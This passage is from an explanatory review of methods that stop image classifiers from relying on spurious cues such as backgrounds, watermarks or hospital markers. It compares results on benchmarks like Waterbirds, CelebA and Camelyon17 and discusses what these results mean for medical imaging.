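| Follicles | 48.1 | 66.7 | 66.7 | 66.7 | 66.7 | 70.8 |
| Mean | 22.3 | 63.4 | 60.5 | 48.4 | 47.9 | 35.8 |

#### Simple and complex cues

With ordinary training, the network did much worse on the worst group when the spurious feature was simple, such as brightness or a watermark, than when it was gender, which a network must infer from many details of a face. Delzer and Bender attribute this to simplicity bias. The difference between the two CelebA tasks could also arise because hair colour is an easier core feature than a smile. But the core feature in Squares, the brightness of a small square, is simple too, and the network still failed there, so the simplicity of the spurious feature probably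 matters.

#### How the repairs ranked

Delzer and Bender ranked the methods by average-group accuracy. CFKD came first on six of the nine datasets and second on two, and RR-ClArC was second overall.

RR-ClArC is the most direct test of the cause, because it penalises sensitivity to the spurious feature and adds no minority images. On symmetric Camelyon17 it raised worst-group accuracy from 9.2% to 68.7%. If the only problem were that minority images are rare, this penalty should have done little. More training alone is also unlikely to explain the gain, since the original network already classified every training image correctly.

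CFKD's lead is harder to interpret. Its teacher was a second network trained on data without the spurious correlation, so CFKD benefited from information the other methods didn't receive. Bender also led the development of CFKD, so an independent comparison would be useful.

The two older methods, last-layer retraining and group DRO, were at a disadvantage. Delzer and Bender had no spare images for last-layer retraining, so on most datasets they reused 32 training images, eight per group. The network usually classified all 32 correctly already, so there was almost no loss to reduce. Poor results here don't show that the embedding lacked the core feature. The method did well on Follicles, where there were 93 images per group and the network had initially classified only 81.6% of them correctly. Group DRO had a similar problem because the researchers applied it to networks that had already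 finished ordinary training.

### Choosing a model without group labels

Most repairs have settings to choose, such as the strength of a penalty or the number of training steps. Delzer and Bender chose these settings by average-group accuracy on the validation set for every method except CFKD. With two validation images in a minority group, the group's measured accuracy can only be 0%, 50% or 100%. A model that is right on 40% of the group has a 16% chance of classifying both images correctly, so a search over many settings can easily select a poor model.

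Wrong group labels make model selection even less reliable. Delzer and Bender also tried to infer the groups by clustering the network's saliency maps, but this worked well only on Squares. On symmetric Smiling, just 6 of the 30 images they assigned to one minority group belonged there, and RR-ClArC's worst-group accuracy fell from 32.6% to 12.6%. Another candidate model would have done about as well as the best one with true labels, so the wrong labels mainly harmed model selection.

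The choice of criterion may also explain some of the differences between published results on Waterbirds. Roder and Schweighofer used overall validation accuracy to decide when to stop training, whereas the earlier results for group DRO and last-layer retraining in Garg and colleagues' list used validation group labels.

| Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds | Earlier results | Roder and Schweighofer | The same, without minority images in training |
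|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 63.3% | 74.9% | 33.4% |
| Group DRO | 90.7% | 82.2% | 27.6% |
| Last-layer retraining | 92.1% | 90.7% | 15.1% |

Group DRO beat ordinary training by 27 points in the earlier results but by only 7 in the newer ones. The results for ordinary training also differ, so the selection criterion can't be the only difference between the experiments. Waterbirds makes selection unusually easy because each type of bird appears equally often on both backgrounds in its validation set. Even overall accuracy then reflects performance on the minority groups, which it wouldn't if the validation set had the same bias as the training data.

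Yang and colleagues (2023) compared many of these methods under common conditions in a benchmark called SubpopBench. They found that choosing the model with the best accuracy on its worst class worked surprisingly well and required no group labels. But this could fail on data like Delzer and Bender's symmetric sets, where a model that uses only the spurious feature is right on 98% of both classes. Delzer and Bender cite the benchmark among several comparisons with mixed results, some of which found that ordinary training could match or beat the specialised methods.

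### Repairs that find the groups themselves

Garg and colleagues' method, *neural classification trees*, uses the model's errors in place of group labels. After a first round of training, it divides each class into an "easy" branch of images the model classified correctly and a "hard" branch of images it got wrong. It gives each branch its own output and trains again, sometimes splitting the branches once more. For a new image, the branch with the highest score determines the class.

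The method works if the first model's errors are mostly minority images. Let ρ be the share of images in which the background matches the label, and ε the share in which the model's answer doesn't follow the background. If ε is the same in every group, the share of errors that are minority images is

(1 − ε)(1 − ρ) / [ερ + (1 − ε)(1 − ρ)]

For ρ = 0.95 and ε = 0.02, minority images make up 72% of the images in the hard branches, although they are only 5% of all images. At ε = 0.2 their share falls to 17%, and the rest would be majority images that are difficult for other reasons. The method therefore finds the minority groups best when the first model relies heavily on the background.

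On Waterbirds, the hard branches received 82.2% of the land birds on water and 74.4% of the water birds on land. Worst-group accuracy was 88.0%, compared with 63.3% for ordinary training and 76.2% for GEORGE, which clusters the network's features. On CelebA hair colour, worst-group accuracy rose from 40.3% to 86.1%, but average accuracy fell from 95.7% to 88.4%.

Another of their datasets tests the effect of rarity without a misleading background. The classifier must tell the digits 0–4 from 5–9, and the training data contain only 5% of the usual number of 8s. Ordinary training still reached 93.9% accuracy in the worst group, and the tree method did no better. Digits are easy to recognise, but the result shows that a rare subclass doesn't always have a high error rate.

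Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Let Samples Speak*, find minority images by their position in the embedding. In their theoretical model, the core feature has strength 1 and the spurious feature has strength B. An average minority image is closer to the centre of the wrong class than to that of its own when

(2ρ − 1)B² > 1

At ρ = 0.95, the spurious feature's strength B has to be above about 1.05 for its minority images to stand out in this way. The method takes the equally weighted average of the two group centres in each class and moves the embeddings towards it. The researchers report an average gain of 20% in worst-group accuracy over ordinary training.

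A repair can also change only the data and keep ordinary training. Fazla and Hashemi (2026), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, separately estimate the difficulty of each image's core and spurious features, then select images using both scores. They report that ordinary training on a selected 10% of Waterbirds improved worst-group accuracy by 11.33%. Like the benefit of subsampling the majority, this suggests that the mixture of training images can matter more than their number.

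### Several cues at once

All these tests share a weakness, which is that a repaired model may have switched from the background to another spurious feature. *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (Li, Evtimov and colleagues, 2023) reports that reducing reliance on one shortcut can increase reliance on others.

The earlier worked example shows how this can happen. The bird's shape indicates the right class in 90% of photographs and the background in 95%. Suppose the light also indicates the right class in 92%, and the three cues are independent given the class. Their log-odds are 2.20, 2.94 and 2.44. Any two outweigh the third, so the best rule follows the majority. After a repair makes the background uninformative, the best rule follows the light whenever it disagrees with the shape.

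| Photographs | Accuracy before the repair | Accuracy after the repair |
|---|---|---|
| Background misleading | 82.8% | 92% |
| Light misleading | 85.5% | 0% |

If the researchers had recorded only the background, they would have seen worst-group accuracy rise from 82.8% to 92% and concluded that the repair had worked. That rise would show that the background had caused errors, but not that the model now used the bird. Similarly, better accuracy after last-layer retraining doesn't prove that the embedding contained the core feature if another spurious feature still predicts the label in the balanced images.

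Unplanned cues occur in practice. When Delzer and Bender searched for groups in Camelyon17, their clustering picked out a black bar that appeared in only one class. In CelebA Blond, it grouped the portraits by background colour instead of gender.

Recording more cues and testing every combination can leave very few images in each group. With two classes and ten yes-or-no cues there are 2,048 groups, so a dataset the size of Waterbirds would have about two images per group. Methods based on errors don't need a list of cues, but they can miss a cue that rarely causes errors in the available data. CFKD could in principle correct several cues at once, because it can alter a different feature in each copy of an image. Delzer and Bender considered only one spurious feature at a time, so their results don't test this.

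### From benchmarks to hospital data

Most of these repairs target one known cue, but hospital images can differ in markers, contrast, patient position and treatment at once. Garg and colleagues' results on skin images give some reason to doubt these repairs. Many of the harmless lesions in that collection have a coloured patch beside them. Ordinary training reached an AUC of 0.957 overall and 0.922 on images without patches, and none of the eight repairs they compared improved either figure by more than 0.002.

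There may have been little to repair in this test. The dataset has no group of malignant lesions with patches, so it can't show whether a classifier would miss a melanoma because of a patch. For the same reason, these results don't show that the repairs would fail on such a case.

The results on Delzer and Bender's medical datasets are more encouraging, since several methods substantially improved worst-group accuracy on symmetric Camelyon17 and on Follicles. But the researchers strengthened the correlation in Camelyon17 themselves. Follicles has a natural correlation but only about 150 test images, so a few images in a small group can change worst-group accuracy by many points.

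Some hospital datasets also lack the minority cases that group DRO and last-layer retraining need. The early COVID-19 collections had none, so neither method could have worked on them. CFKD can create the missing cases, but only if its image generator can change the hospital's traces in an image without changing the signs of disease, and if the teacher can tell the two apart.

A repair's success is established only for the groups that the researchers tested. The Camelyon17 models learned from images taken at two hospitals, and the repairs made them more accurate on new mixtures of images from the same two. Testing the repaired models on images from the other hospitals in the original collection could show whether the models recognise cancer under an unfamiliar colour cast.
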